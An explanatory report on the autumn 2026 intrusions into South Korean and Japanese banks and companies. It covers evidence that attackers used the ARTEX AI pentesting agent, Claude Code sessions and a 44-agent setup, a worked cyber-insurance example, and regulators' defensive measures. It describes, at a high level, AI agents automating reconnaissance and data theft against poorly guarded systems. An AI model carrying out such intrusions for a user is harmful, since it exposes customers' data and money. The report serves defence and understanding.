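# How companies and cyber insurers responded to the 2026 AI-linked attacks on Japan and South Korea

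## The attacks of autumn 2026 and the basics of cyber insurance

In the autumn of 2026, intruders broke into banks, lenders, retailers and public-service suppliers in South Korea and Japan. They mostly copied customer records, but in some cases they locked computer systems and demanded a ransom, and in a few they stole money. Security firms traced some of the attacks to ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI agent for penetration testing. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. An AI agent is software in which an AI model carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools and reacting to the results.

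The victims had to pay investigators, repair systems and answer to the people whose data had leaked. Some had cyber insurance, which covers a company's own costs after a computer intrusion or failure, its liability to others, or both. It is harder to determine how much of the damage AI caused, so this report uses "AI-linked attack" loosely to mean any intrusion in which investigators found or suspect the use of AI tools, however much of the work the AI did.

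### South Korea from 30 September

NewsTomato's *보험·증권도 AI 활용 침투 흔적…금융권 해킹 위협 확산* (2026) dates the start of the South Korean attacks to the 30 September breach at Shinhan Bank, one of the country's largest commercial banks. Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that the breach affected about 25,000 customers and exposed details including names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. On 2 October, two more big banks reported breaches, which affected 119 customers at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, according to Lee's *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

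By 5 October the list extended well beyond the large banks. NewsTomato named the banks Woori, NongHyup and BNK Busan, the savings banks Yegaram and Welcome, the consumer lender Hyundai Capital, and the online lending platforms PFCT and Mouda. Two networks of cooperative lenders had seen similar attempts. Trade associations also found traces of an intruder at one or two insurance companies and one or two brokerages, but no sign at that point that data had been taken. Yegaram turned out to be the largest early case. About 40,000 people were affected there, according to Singapore press reports cited in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

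Reuters reported on 9 October that two mega-churches (very large Protestant congregations), as well as nine banks, were investigating attacks. Claims Journal ran the story as *South Korea, Japan Buffeted By Hacks As AI Lowers Bar For Cybercriminals* (2026).

The intruder mostly got in through secondary systems. It entered one bank through a service that outside loan brokers use to check on applications, and another through a system that supports employees working from their phones. Neither is part of the core banking platform that holds accounts and moves money, which helps to explain why a lot of data leaked in the first weeks but little money disappeared.

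### Japan in the same weeks

The Japanese victims had less in common with one another. Reuters named Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and the convenience-store chain Lawson as companies affected by the surge, but gave no date or number of records for any of them. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, provide the missing details for two of the three companies.

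Daiwa's 220,000 exposed records leaked through Scala Communications, an IT vendor. The intruder who compromised Scala reached the customer data of several of its clients, including 100,000 records belonging to Citizen Watch. SoftBank's subsidiary IDC Frontier, which rents out cloud computing and data-center services, said on 7 October that ransomware (software that locks a victim's systems until someone pays) had disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients. Because of the outage, the frozen-food distributor Nissui stopped shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police headquarters went down.

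An intrusion at a third supplier, Arcadia, which runs emergency-alert systems, affected nearly 800 entities, at least 111 of them municipalities. On 9 October Masaaki Taira, who leads the governing party's cybersecurity work, called the situation a "national cyberspace emergency".

The difference between Daiwa's case and IDC Frontier's matters for insurance because a company can be covered for one kind of loss and have very little cover for the other. After a theft of records, a company sends letters and apologies to customers and faces legal claims from them. When a data center goes down, both the center and its clients lose sales.

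### What the victim counts measure

The published totals look as if they describe one growing number. They don't. Five of them, in date order:

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7 institutions, at least 68,000 people | South Korean financial institutions with reported breaches | Smalley |
| 8–9 October | 9 banks | South Korean banks that disclosed an attack, or that local media named as targets | AsiaOne |
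| 14 October | 16 firms, about 100,000 records | South Korean financial firms of every type with hacking damage known to the regulator | 도 |
| 16 October | "Tens of millions" of records | Personal records leaked from organizations of every kind in both countries | Sim and Teo |
| 5 November | 37 firms, 40 incidents, about 473,000 records | Incidents that South Korean financial firms reported from 30 September to 3 November | 도 |

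The first row comes from Smalley (2026), *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Two institutions, Shinhan and Yegaram, account for about 65,000 of the 68,000 people in this early total.

AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), also a Reuters story, states explicitly that the nine banks were targets, so a bank could be on the list without having lost any data. The figure of 16 firms comes from the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, and includes savings banks, consumer lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. 도 (2026) reported it in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*. The nine banks are almost certainly not all among the 16 firms, because even the regulator's November list of 37 firms contains only four banks. The other five most likely kept the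 intruder out or found that nothing had leaked.

The count rose from 16 firms to 37 partly because of later breaches in October and partly because the authorities were searching for more victims. By 6 October they had 33 internet addresses tied to the attacks. They then checked other firms for traffic from the attackers' addresses, and the regulator warned on 14 October that this might reveal more victims. A break-in from the first week of the attacks could therefore be added to the count as late as the fifth week.

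In October the regulator found names, contact details, email addresses and resident registration numbers (the national identity number) among the leaked records, but no account or card numbers. By November the list also included account numbers and employees' details, though still no account passwords, according to 도 (2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*. The English summary in The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) instead says that the leak included no names, identity numbers or account numbers. The Korean account is probably correct, because it is more detailed and agrees with the October findings.

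Thieves had also taken about 1 billion won, roughly $745,000, from some small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lenders. The money came from accounts where these firms pool customers' funds, and the regulator knew of no individual customer who had lost money.

Nearly all of the tens of millions of lost records are Japanese. Sim and Teo write "millions" in their headline and "tens of millions" in their text, and the company figures they list support the larger phrase. The software firm SOURCENEXT lost 22.51 million customer records, the travel site Skyticket 14.64 million, Burger King 11.18 million, the restaurant chain Yakiniku King 10.78 million and the karaoke operator Big Echo 8.72 million. South Korea's financial firms lost 473,000, less than one percent of the almost 68 million lost by those five companies. These figures count records rather than people, so a customer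 of three of the companies may be counted three times, and an account unused for ten years still counts.

### The evidence that attackers used AI

A Chinese security engineer who goes by the name Autumn published ARTEX this year on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ARTEX directs outside AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, through the steps of a security test. Its GitHub page limited it to study, research and local checks and ruled out use against live systems, but those terms could not stop a thief from using it. On 9 October, after the bank attacks had made the tool notorious, The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that the developer would release no more public versions and offer no more support, which does not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

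The best evidence on the South Korean attacks is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report published on 7 October by the US security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers linked the intrusions they studied to a single internet address. The machine at that address held a working copy of ARTEX and a folder that the attacker had left open to anyone. Files there led the researchers to a second server, in Hong Kong, which held ARTEX settings and saved sessions from Claude Code, the coding agent made by the US company Anthropic. Coker gives the fullest account of these finds. They are strong evidence because the researchers could read the instructions the attacker had typed, and so did not have to guess from the speed or style of an attack that a machine was behind it.

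The suspect's description also comes from those sessions. In one, the user asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher, giving an age of 26, a location in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong and other personal details. In others, the user asked where criminals sell stolen Korean data, which suggests a financial motive. CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, and thinks the résumé details likely belong to the attacker. The inference from the résumé is the weakest, since people invent things on résumés, and a man who answered the phone number in the report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed who the attacker is, how far the intrusions reached or how much data was taken.

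CrowdStrike went further and said that this person probably could not have carried out the campaign without AI. Adam Meyers, who heads the team responsible, put it more strongly. When Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked him what exactly the AI had enabled such an unskilled attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." He was just as firm that the banks' own "poor hygiene" had let the attack succeed, because they had tested their central banking systems and neglected the ones around them. Both can be true, because AI made up for the skill the attacker lacked and the neglected systems meant that not much skill was needed. But the claim about what the attacker could have done alone is an expert's judgment from reading the sessions, and nobody can test it by rerunning the campaign without AI.

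In Japan the evidence came from GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, the security arm of the internet company GMO Internet Group. On 14 October the firm judged from victims' logs that AI was probably behind recent intrusions. Five days later it had firmer evidence. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) describes ARTEX running on infrastructure that an attacker had used against Japanese companies. The firm observed about 20 Japanese targets of that infrastructure, nine of them in the same line of business, and almost none outside Japan. GMO Internet Group soon had a break-in of its own, as Stan (2026) reported in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*.

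The researchers then looked for servers that behaved similarly and found six more that used AI against mainly Japanese companies. Each focused on particular industries, such as gift vouchers and retail, insurance and finance, or online shops. Of all the companies the researchers confirmed as targets, eight had already announced data leaks in September or October.

The evidence connects the two countries less closely than the headlines suggest. Anyone could download ARTEX until 9 October, so finding it in both countries shows that the attackers had the same tool, but not that they were the same people. A shared server is much better evidence of a shared attacker, and CrowdStrike has that evidence for the Korean intrusions it examined. GMO infers from the similar method that the Korean campaign had a Japanese counterpart, with separate machines for each, and treats the eight leaks as a sign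 of one group with several victims. *AI Tool That Hacked Korean Banks Was Used in Japan* (Negishi, 2026) reports the same finding more cautiously, saying that one group "may be" behind multiple breaches. This caution seems right, since neither CrowdStrike nor GMO has published a link between the Korean server and the Japanese ones.

The presence of ARTEX on some servers also does not mean that AI was used in every breach. GMO matched AI-using servers to eight companies that had announced leaks, a small part of the Japanese wave. Police in Japan have separately counted 53 companies hit by Qilin, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. In South Korea, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) described attacks by suspected AI agents, but on the same day the regulator was still investigating whether the incidents were connected, whether one attacker was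 responsible and whether AI had played a part. Reuters found that in many of the breaches across both countries, the authorities did not yet know whether or how the intruders had used AI.

### One insurance claim from start to finish

Even so, the attacks had begun to cost companies money. Karen Wu, an analyst at the credit-rating agency Fitch, wrote in early October that the Korean breaches had caused no material financial losses so far, but that regulatory penalties, compensation for customers and higher security spending would follow. A cyber policy may cover only some of those costs. The following hypothetical claim shows how coverage works.

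An online shop with 200,000 customers buys a one-year cyber policy starting 1 October for a premium of $60,000. The policy has a limit of $3 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible of $100,000, the part of a loss the shop must bear before the insurer pays anything.

**Notification.** One Monday in November, an administrator sees that somebody copied the customer database overnight. The shop takes its website offline and calls the insurer. This call is a claim notification, a policyholder's report that an incident may lead to a claim. The insurer pays nothing yet, but it opens a file and sets aside an estimate of the eventual cost, known as a reserve. Policies generally require prompt notice, and many liability policies cover only claims or incidents that the customer reports while the policy is in force. Sensible companies therefore report anything that looks bad, and many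 notifications never lead to a payment.

**Investigation.** The shop now needs incident response, in which experts investigate the intrusion, remove the intruder and restore systems. Many insurers keep a list of firms that have agreed rates in advance, and want to approve any other firm before the customer hires it. For a small company, quick access to these experts can be as valuable as the payout. While they work, the insurer checks whether the loss happened in the policy year, whether the shop truthfully answered the security questions on its application, and whether an exclusion applies, which is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the cover.

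First-party cover is the part of a policy that pays the insured company's own costs, such as investigation, recovery and lost profit. If an attack takes a shop offline for six days, for example, this cover can pay for some of the profit it loses. Cover for lost profit usually starts only after a waiting period of some hours, so a brief outage may not lead to any payment for lost profit.

**Liability.** Months later a group of customers sues the shop. Liability cover is the part of a policy that pays what the insured company legally owes to others, such as customers whose data leaked, and it normally pays for the company's lawyers too. If the shop sends every customer a gift voucher as an apology before anyone has shown that it legally owes them anything, the insurer may refuse to reimburse it unless the policy says otherwise. In many countries, the law also does not let a company insure against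 a regulator's fine.

Two years after the break-in, the bill looks like this:

| Cost | Amount | Part of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators and legal advice | $400,000 | First-party |
| Restoring the systems | $250,000 | First-party |
| Letters and a call center for 200,000 customers | $400,000 | First-party |
| Profit lost while offline, after the waiting period | $350,000 | First-party |
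| Settlement with customers | $2,000,000 | Liability |
| Lawyers in the customers' case | $300,000 | Liability |
| **Total** | **$3,700,000** | |

The shop pays the first $100,000. That leaves $3.6 million, which is over the $3 million limit, so the insurer pays $3 million. The shop bears $700,000 in all, plus any fine and any vouchers. Without the lawsuit, the total would have been $1.4 million, and the insurer would have paid $1.3 million. Liability costs often push a loss over the limit, and they also take the longest to settle.

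**Reinsurance.** Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. Suppose this insurer gives reinsurers half of the premium on every cyber policy it sells, and they pay half of every claim in return. Of the $3 million here, the reinsurers pay $1.5 million and the insurer pays the other $1.5 million. Under another common arrangement, reinsurers pay only once the insurer's losses from a single event exceed a set amount.

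That second arrangement exists because of accumulation risk, the risk that one cause, such as a shared software flaw, produces claims from many policyholders at once. A fire in Osaka does not damage a warehouse in Sapporo, but the break-in at Scala Communications exposed the customers of both Daiwa and Citizen Watch. If an insurer covers a dozen clients of the same vendor, a single attack on that vendor could lead to claims from all of them.

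### Premiums and the loss ratio

Two figures appear often in reports on insurers' results. Direct written premium is the total premium an insurer charges on the policies it sells, before it passes any on to reinsurers. The shop's $60,000 counts toward it in full in the year of sale, but the insurer earns that money only as it provides the cover. By 31 December, after three of the twelve months, it has earned $15,000.

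The loss ratio is claims costs divided by premiums earned over the same period. Say the insurer earns $10 million in cyber premiums in a year and its claims cost $6 million. The loss ratio is 60 percent. If commissions, salaries and other expenses take another $3 million, $1 million is left over. Now add the shop's $3 million to the claims. The ratio rises to 90 percent, and with the same expenses the insurer has spent $12 million against $10 million of income. (Handing half of everything to reinsurers leaves the percentage where it was, because premiums and claims shrink together.)

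An early loss ratio can be misleading, though, because claims costs include reserves, which are estimates. In the first weeks, nobody knew that the shop's customers would sue. If the insurer set aside $500,000 that November, its accounts for the year showed a loss ratio of 65 percent. The true figure was 90 percent, but that only became clear two years later. Any loss ratio that an insurer reports for the last months of 2026 will also rest on early estimates.

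## How South Korean financial firms tightened their defenses

### The systems the intruders used

South Korean banks had concentrated their security on the systems that customers use, such as internet and mobile banking, but the intruders got in through other systems. 이 (2026), in *[금융 보안 비상③] 업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'*, lists the entry point at four banks. Shinhan lost data through a system for loan brokers, KB Kookmin through a work system for employees, and Hana through one that supports its sales staff. At BNK Busan, the intruders used a web page connected to a mobile sales tool, and the leaked details belonged to outside developers, not customers.

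All four systems could be reached from the internet, although only employees, brokers and contractors needed them. Different teams and suppliers build such systems over the years, and as people leave, banks can forget some of them and leave them unrepaired. Many of these systems also have weaker authentication, the step that confirms who a user is, than a banking app does. 이데일리's *점검 또 점검해도 기본 보안 ‘미흡’…금융권 해킹 16개사로 확산* (2026) reports that the October inspections found firms where authentication was missing. Contractors add to the problem because they need accounts but often work on devices that the bank does not manage.

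The law already required every financial firm to have an outside specialist check its systems for weaknesses at least once a year. But those checks did not cover the loan-broker and staff systems, according to *금융당국, 해킹 우려 확대에 보안 강화책 '조속 발표'...'망분리 규제완화'는 유지* (김, 2026). The rules had never clearly defined what a check must include, so firms mostly had their core systems examined.

Banks sometimes left even known weaknesses unfixed for a long time. On 4 October, 서 and 박 (2026), in *AI 해킹 비상… 은행 4777건 취약점 드러났다 [금융권 전방위 해킹]*, reported 4,777 weaknesses at South Korean banks, some of them long neglected. The figures came from the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms and had given them to a lawmaker. The delays are more worrying than the total, which is a poor measure of danger because one serious flaw can matter more than a thousand small ones.

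Regulators had raised the threat of AI attacks with financial firms beforehand. On 10 June, the chairman of the Financial Services Commission discussed the threat from advanced AI with the heads of five large financial groups, according to the commission's *FSC Chairman Holds Meeting with Financial Holding Companies* (2026). On 9 September, three weeks before the Shinhan breach, the supervisor met the sector's security chiefs and asked for stronger defenses against AI hacking, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026).

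### The emergency meeting and the October deadlines

On Sunday 4 October the Commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, held an emergency meeting with the supervisor, the trade associations, seven large firms and the police. Firms were to block all outside access to their systems except where the work required it. Lee also warned that the regulators would hold strictly accountable any firm that fell to an attack whose details they had already shared, 박 (2026) reported the same day in *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 全금융권 소집…“유사 사고시 엄정 책임*. The authorities also shared their list of 28 attacking internet addresses, with duplicates removed.

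Every firm then had to inspect itself. Banks and card companies had two days, until 6 October, while insurers, brokerages, savings banks and electronic-finance firms (such as payment companies) had until 8 October. Meanwhile, the Commission, the supervisor and the Financial Security Institute, the sector's security center, began on-site investigations at firms that had reported a breach, according to NewsTomato. On-site investigators can establish how an intruder got in and what data was taken, but they can visit only a few firms at a time. Self-inspections cover the whole sector in a week, though their quality depends on the firm.

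The meeting had left out the agencies that sell insurance on behalf of several insurers. On 6 October the supervisor met their association, which agreed to ask its 93 member agencies whether they had been attacked, how they had responded and who handled their security. 박 (2026), in *금융권 덮친 해킹 위협…GA업계도 실태파악 나선다*, explains that this mattered because the agencies hold customers' medical histories as well as financial details, and connect to the systems of insurers and database companies. A small agency could therefore leak more sensitive data than a bank, or give an intruder a way into a larger company. The survey was still much less demanding than the exercise the banks had to complete.

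### The 12-point self-assessment

The authorities gave firms a 12-item checklist. 이 names five areas it covered: weaknesses in internet-facing systems, login and permission checks, blocking of the known attack addresses, signs of attempted or successful intrusion, and live security monitoring. According to 박's report on insurance agencies, the instructions from the 4 October meeting also covered patches, contractors' access and the amount of personal data that each system stores or displays.

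The table lists the main controls in those two accounts. The times are rough estimates, and an old system can take far longer than a new one.

| Control | What it blocks | How fast a bank can install it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block known attack addresses | More attempts from the same machines | Hours | The attacker can move to a new address |
| Close unnecessary outside access | Any direct attack on that system from the internet | Hours, once the bank knows the system exists | Forgotten systems, and those that must stay online |
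| List all internet-facing systems | Nothing directly, but the other controls depend on it | Days for a first list, months for a complete one | Systems that staff or suppliers add later |
| Check logins and permissions | Strangers, and users who ask for records that are not theirs | Days to months | Dishonest staff, or a thief with an approved device |
| Install security patches | Attacks through flaws that the software's maker has fixed | Hours to weeks, including tests | Unknown flaws, and software that no longer gets patches |
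| Store and show less personal data | No break-ins, but it reduces what a thief can copy | Weeks to months | Data that employees really need |
| Watch systems around the clock | No break-ins, but it shortens them | Months, or weeks with an outside service | Thefts that finish before anyone reacts |

Blocking an attacker's addresses is one of the quickest controls, but it also stops working soonest. A firm can block 28 addresses in an afternoon, and the attacker can rent a new one just as quickly. Closing a system to the internet is also quick and lasts much longer, so it is the best of the emergency measures. But brokers who used that system from their own offices must then find another way to work.

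A patch can break the system it is supposed to protect, and a bank whose services go down may face a penalty from its regulator. In July the Commission tried to remove the fear of penalties by waiving sanctions for minor outages caused by security patching, 박 (2026) reported in *보안 패치 업데이트 서두를 수 있도록"...금융위, 미토스 대응 전산장애 면책*. Three months later, missing patches were still among the main failings.

The results came on 14 October: 425 of 555 firms passed and 130, or 23.4 percent, fell short. According to 도, the common failings were missing patches, poor control of software that its maker no longer supported, and a lack of 24-hour monitoring. Electronic-finance firms and online lending platforms had more weaknesses than others. *16개사 10만건 정보 유출에 CEO 책임 강화 검토"…금융위, 2차 긴급 대응 회의* (박, 2026) quotes Shin Jin-chang, the Commission's secretary general, as saying it was "very painful" that firms had still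 not done the basics. According to the same article, Shin said the regulators had ordered sector-wide checks several times before, including after a data leak at Lotte Card and after the alarm over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The 130 failures are more informative than the 425 passes. A firm has little reason to invent a weakness, so the failures are probably real, but a pass may only mean that the firm didn't look in the right place. Han Min-soo, a lawmaker of the governing Democratic Party, made this point in parliament on 19 October, 11 days after the first survey's last deadline, and asked the supervisor to verify the firms that had passed. Its governor, Lee Chan-jin, replied that he had already ordered a new survey of exposed systems, according to 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시*.

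### What zero trust would change in a bank

At the 4 October meeting, Lee Eog-weon also urged firms to rebuild their security on zero trust, a design that checks every user, device and request, including those already inside the network. In the older design, a user past the outer barrier can often move around with few further checks.

Under the older design, for example, a loan broker who wants to know whether a bank has approved a customer's application types a name and password, and the system then answers any request. Under zero trust, the bank would first check that the request comes from a registered device and require a second proof of identity, such as a code on the broker's phone. It would then check each request separately, and the broker could see only the applications that he or she had submitted. If the account suddenly began requesting hundreds of records at 3 a.m., the system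 would cut it off or require new proof of identity. Because the broker system could exchange only a few kinds of data with the rest of the bank, an intruder who took it over would still have no easy way to reach the customer database.

Park Chun-sik, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, said that recent attackers combine login IDs, email addresses and phone numbers from older leaks to pass as ordinary users. A password is weak protection against that, and a registered device is much better because the attacker would also need to steal or imitate it.

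Two banks, Woori and NongHyup, had something close to this. Both faced similar break-in attempts, but neither had a confirmed leak by 19 October. Woori said it lets staff log in only with designated tablets or phones. NongHyup said it had no separate external system for loan brokers that could be attacked. The supervisor's governor credited both with getting the basics right. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of banks and relies on their own explanations, and the intruder may have tried harder elsewhere. Han asked the supervisor to test whether the two measures had stopped the attacks before making them a standard for others, and the governor said he would look into it himself.

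Zero trust takes a large bank years to build, because the bank must identify every system, user and device, decide who may see what, and rewrite or replace old programs that cannot check each request. Zero trust also offers little protection against a flaw in the software that does the checking.

Regulators have another reason to want zero trust. South Korean rules have long required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which makes it hard to use AI tools that run on outside servers. The Commission wants to lift this rule, partly so that banks can use AI to defend themselves, and its task force is considering zero trust as one of the replacements. The plan comes weeks after a wave of break-ins, but the separation had not protected the systems at Shinhan or Hana, which outsiders could reach anyway. However, a bank that connects its internal network to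 the internet before the new checks work will be less safe than it was in September.

### What the banks did

The four breached banks described their first measures to 이 in early October. Hana cut off outside access to its sales-support system and began strengthening the login. It also planned to use an AI tool to examine its other internet-facing services. BNK Busan blocked the web page that had leaked and checked its other public pages. KB Kookmin ran penetration tests to look for other ways in and shared its findings with the other companies in its group. Shinhan checked all its services, blocked hostile addresses as it identified them and called in outside specialists.

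Some measures dealt with the aftermath of a leak. KB and Hana watched more closely for unusual payments, in case criminals used the stolen details against customers. Shinhan planned to monitor Telegram and the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers don't reach, for signs of its data. These measures can reduce the harm to customers, but they don't prevent further intrusions.

By 20 October the banks had moved on to leak detection and outsourced data. *해킹 확산에 은행권, 개인정보 보호체계 대거 손본다* (류, 2026) reports that Shinhan was building a system to scan employees' outgoing email for personal data and require a manager's approval before any message containing it is sent. Shinhan also planned to rebuild the leak-prevention systems at its foreign branches. Email scanning is a sensible protection against careless or dishonest employees, but it would not have helped at the end of September,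 when the data left through the loan-broker system.

KB corrected its outsourcing records to renew an international privacy certificate that no other South Korean bank holds. Some contracts with outside companies had listed different personal data from the bank's published privacy policy, and its chart of where data goes had left out some of the outsourcing. Accurate records would not stop an intruder, but after a break-in at a supplier, a bank can use them to find out within hours whose data the supplier held.

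The banks' statements to 이 include no budgets or staffing figures, so it is hard to tell a large program from a small one. In a press statement, a bank can use "strengthening security" to describe closing a web page, which costs almost nothing, or replacing the login on every staff system, which could take a large team several years.

Everspin, a South Korean firm that sells protection for websites, announced on 7 October that its product had detected attempted attacks with the characteristics of ARTEX at some of its financial customers. The evidence shown with this claim is the company's own list of addresses. 주 (2026), in *에버스핀, ‘에버세이프 웹’으로 금융 고객사서 실제 ARTEX 공격 탐지*, quotes Everspin's chief executive calling the product the only one proven against real ARTEX attacks, which goes well beyond that evidence. However, Everspin also said that banks still need proper logins, limits on access and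 prompt repairs, and that its product does not replace them.

### The second wave

On 28 October the supervisor's governor said hackers had hit several major investment firms the day before. *Korea Financial Firms Hit By More Hacks as Asia Breaches Grow* (Lee and Lim, 2026) names two companies that reported unauthorized access. Mirae Asset Global Investments, which managed $461 billion at the end of September, said someone had entered some of its business web systems. Daishin Securities said the personal and credit information of 38,490 customers had leaked, including names, postal addresses and email addresses. The leaked account and mobile phone numbers were encrypted.

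The attacks described as a "wave" may have been separate events. Daishin had noticed suspicious access on 17 October, ten days before the attacks that the governor described. It is unclear whether the same people were responsible, or whether they used the same flaw as in September. The targets were similar, though. Daishin's intruder reached a server that supports remote account opening, and Mirae's reached business web systems. On 5 November Lee Eog-weon said that many of the breaches since his October orders had again come through neglected secondary systems, and that some firms had failed to prepare even after a break-in at another company in their group, according to 도 (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준 [종합]*.

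Daishin is the best test of whether the October checks could have prevented a leak, because its dates are known. Brokerages had to finish their self-inspections by 8 October, nine days before Daishin noticed the access. A server for opening accounts remotely is the kind of outward-facing system that firms were supposed to examine. If Daishin was one of the 425 firms that passed, its inspection missed a weak server. If it was one of the 130 that fell short, it had found problems but had not fixed them all in time. Either way, a thorough inspection with prompt repairs might have prevented the leak, if an inspector could have found the weakness.

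An intruder may have used a flaw that was not yet public. In late October, organizations around the world were racing to patch critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, though Lee and Lim do not link those flaws to Daishin or Mirae. No firm could have found an undisclosed flaw with a checklist on 8 October. An accurate list of systems would still have helped a firm see at once which servers to patch.

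### Are checklists too slow?

An AI agent can look for weaknesses at many companies at once, at any time of year. In Everspin's own demonstration, ARTEX completed a set data-collection task on an unprotected sample website in 22 seconds, though the company stressed that this was not the time needed to hack a bank. A yearly inspection covers a firm's systems as they are on one day, and a new server or a newly discovered flaw can make the results outdated the next.

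Self-inspection is also a problem because the people who overlooked a system are often the ones filling in the form. 박 (2026), in *금융 연계 시스템 취약점 점검 자동화…관리 공백 줄여야*, argues for automatic checks of the systems that connect a firm to outsiders, because firms concentrate on their core systems. Another option is to have authorized testers attack firms' systems without warning. The supervisor was already running such exercises in the first half of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Chanjin Inspects Financial Sector Penetration Testing Site*. These tests can reveal entry points that no checklist mentions, but they cover only the firms and systems that the testers have time to try.

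There is still a good case for the checklist. The October inspections found missing patches, missing login checks and abandoned software, all of which firms can fix without advanced technology. Even a fast attacker gains little from a system that has been taken offline. The checklist was too slow mainly because firms had spent years putting off the work it required.

The regulators accepted part of the criticism. On 5 November, Lee Eog-weon told the industry, "What matters more than having inspected is whether you actually removed the risk." He ordered a new inspection of about 580 firms, this time including test systems, temporary systems and the connections that programs use to exchange data. Firms had to record what they checked and why they reached each conclusion, and inspectors would visit those whose work looked careless. The deadline was 30 November for systems on a firm's official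 list and 31 December for those missing from it.

The most important change was a shut-off rule. A firm that finds a weakness serious enough to cause financial loss or a data leak must immediately stop the service and block outside access. According to 도, it may reopen an important service before the repair only with substitute protection and the chief executive's approval. In October, a firm could report a problem and keep operating while it worked on a solution. Now a firm that delays the repair loses the service in the meantime, unless an executive personally accepts the risk of reopening it. The rule's drawback is that it applies only after somebody has found the flaw.

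On 18 November the Commission published a draft regulation to make some of this permanent. According to 도 (2026), *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행*, the draft would require all financial firms under the electronic-finance law to keep an up-to-date list of their IT systems and name a person responsible for each. Firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 employees would need a security inspection every six months instead of every year, covering every system connected directly or indirectly to their electronic-finance systems. The Commission could also demand an immediate inspection after a string of similar attacks or the discovery of a serious flaw in widely used software.

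That last power deals with speed much better than the second yearly inspection, which still leaves a six-month gap, a very long time against an automated attacker. Two other plans would help more: a system through which large firms share details of attacks with the whole sector, and an AI service that continuously looks for weaknesses at smaller firms. The authorities planned to test the sharing system in December and open it to the whole sector in the first quarter of 2027. After the first firm is attacked, the system could give the next target a few hours' warning.

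이 (2026) reported in *대형 금융사 보안 취약점 점검 연 2회로…IT자산 관리 의무화* that five civic groups gathered in front of the supervisor's headquarters on 17 November to demand that it establish who was responsible for the leaks and prevent more of them. The new regulation was not due to take effect until the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the Commission planned to apply the twice-yearly inspections and their wider scope from 30 November as administrative guidance, which has no legal force.

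## How Japanese companies tightened their defenses

### What defenders had to fix

Japan's victims included restaurants, shops, brokerages and their suppliers, so no single regulator could order them all to inspect their systems in a week, as South Korea's had ordered its banks to do. But the weak points were much the same as in South Korea. The best evidence on these weak points came on 23 October from TrendAI, the part of the Japanese security company Trend Micro that serves businesses. *ARTEXだけではない*, by TrendAI researchers Chen and 松川 (2026), examined three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japanese organizations. The servers held tools, lists of targets and records of results, which let the researchers judge how much of the work AI had done.

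AI's role varied widely. In the first case, it handled every stage. The attacker divided the work among 44 AI agents, which tested at least 19 organizations for weaknesses during a short period in October, including at least 16 in Japan, according to TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). The figure of 19 doesn't show how many organizations lost data. In the second case, a person led the attacks and used AI to help plan them and build tools. In the third, the only signs of AI were in the tools.

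The attackers' way in hardly varied. Chen and 松川 say that attackers still enter through outdated internet-facing systems and faulty settings, as they did before AI. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, similarly argues that AI gave the attackers scale in the three cases, but that they still got in mainly through old systems and weak security. A company's forgotten server used to have a fair chance of going unnoticed, but that chance is much smaller when 44 agents are looking.

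Several Japanese experts had made the same point two weeks earlier. 田渕 (2026) collected their answers between 6 and 9 October for the technology site ＠IT, in *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”*. Hiroshi Kawaguchi, who runs a security consultancy, suspected that attackers had used AI but said he had no evidence. He pointed out that the victims' flaws had existed for months or years and that the companies had been lucky until then. Another expert, Sen Ueno, warned that blaming AI distracts from the real cause.

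Toshio Nawa, a researcher at the Institute of Information Security, gave the most practical advice. He would start with three questions:

- How can someone get in from outside? The company lists its remote-access connections and cloud administrator accounts, closes those it doesn't need, and makes sure that somebody has the authority to cut off the rest in an emergency.
- Who can take data out? Checking logins isn't enough, because a thief with a stolen password looks like an ordinary user. The company also needs to notice and limit mass searches and downloads.
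- How does the business restart? A backup is of little use if the intruder can destroy it along with the main system, or if nobody has ever tried to restore from it.

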